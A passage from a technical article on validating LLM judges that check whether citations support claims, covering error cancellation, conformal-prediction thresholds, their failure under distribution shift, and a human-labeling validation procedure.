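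Some researchers instead choose a judge or threshold whose two kinds of error cancel out. Ravikumar's judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other on 201 titles, so its overall rate was off by 4 points. Godbole and Jia found that choosing the threshold this way reliably reduced bias, but whether the errors cancel depends on the share of pairs that are supported. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 gives the right rate when 80% of pairs are supported, and a rate 15 points too high when half are.

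### A threshold that catches most unsupported citations

Someone deciding which citations to check needs more than an accurate overall rate. Goo and colleagues flag citations using a rule based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into decisions with a known error rate. The rule requires a judge that scores each claim-page pair, with higher scores meaning stronger support.

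1. Collect n pairs that people have labeled unsupported, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that the filter may miss.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and find the k-th, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Flag every new pair whose score is at or below that value.

With 99 unsupported pairs and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold.

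This works because a new unsupported pair, if it is the same kind of pair as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, where the rule flags it. This holds however accurate the judge is, but a poor judge will catch 90% of unsupported pairs only by flagging many supported pairs as well.

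Using n + 1 instead of n matters when there are few labels. In a test by Goo and colleagues with 25 unsupported pairs and a target of 90%, the rule caught 92%, while taking the 90% point of the 25 scores caught 85%. With fewer than nine unsupported pairs, k is larger than n, and flagging every pair is the only way to guarantee 90%.

The 90% catch rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 pairs, the true rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. Even if the filter catches 90% of unsupported citations, the share of unsupported citations among those it lets through depends on how common they were before filtering.

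The rule's main assumption is that the new unsupported pairs and the calibration pairs are exchangeable, meaning that a pair's score doesn't depend on which group it belongs to. Goo and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails. They set their threshold on easy cases, made by pairing an answer with the wrong passage from the same research paper. The judge gave these an average score of 0.20. They then applied the threshold to 71 SciFact pairs that people had labeled unsupported, whose average score was 0.50 because the evidence was on the right subject. The threshold, set to catch 90% of the easy cases, caught only 37% of the SciFact pairs.

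The harder pairs were close to a worst case because their evidence contradicted the claim in much the same words. Real mistakes probably fall between the easier and harder pairs. Raising the threshold enough to catch 90% of the harder pairs also flagged about 46% of the citations in the systems' actual answers, up from roughly 3% to 6% at the original threshold. If 5% of those citations were unsupported, about nine in ten flags would be on supported citations, and a better judge would help more than a different threshold.

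Goo and colleagues advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and reset the threshold using the unsupported ones. But flagged citations all score at or below the old threshold, so this method can't raise the threshold or find the higher-scoring errors that the filter misses. The sample has to include citations that the filter let through. The minimum of 200 should also count only unsupported citations, since only those determine the threshold. If 10% of citations are unsupported, a random sample would need about 2,000 labels to contain 200 unsupported ones, or about 1,000 to contain 99.

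### A short validation procedure

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt, threshold and method of extracting page text. If labeled pairs helped to choose any of these, leave them out of the steps below.
2. Draw a random sample of pairs from the current output of each system to be measured. For the hypothetical judge, 300 labels per system would give a margin of about 3.5 points with PPI++. To compare two systems, use their answers to the same questions.
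3. Have two people label each pair from the text that the judge received, without seeing its verdict. Let them mark ambiguous pairs and discuss their disagreements.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, with intervals. If they add up to little more than 1, rely on the human labels alone.
5. Estimate the support rate with PPI++, and publish it with its interval, the judge's raw pass rate and the number of labels.
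6. For a filter, set the threshold with some of the unsupported pairs. Then use the remaining labeled pairs to count how many unsupported citations it catches and how many good ones it flags.
7. Label a new sample whenever the judge, the prompt, the text extraction or the system under study changes. Rerunning the judge on old labeled pairs will reveal a change in the judge, but as Li points out, it can't reveal that a new system makes errors the judge is worse at detecting.
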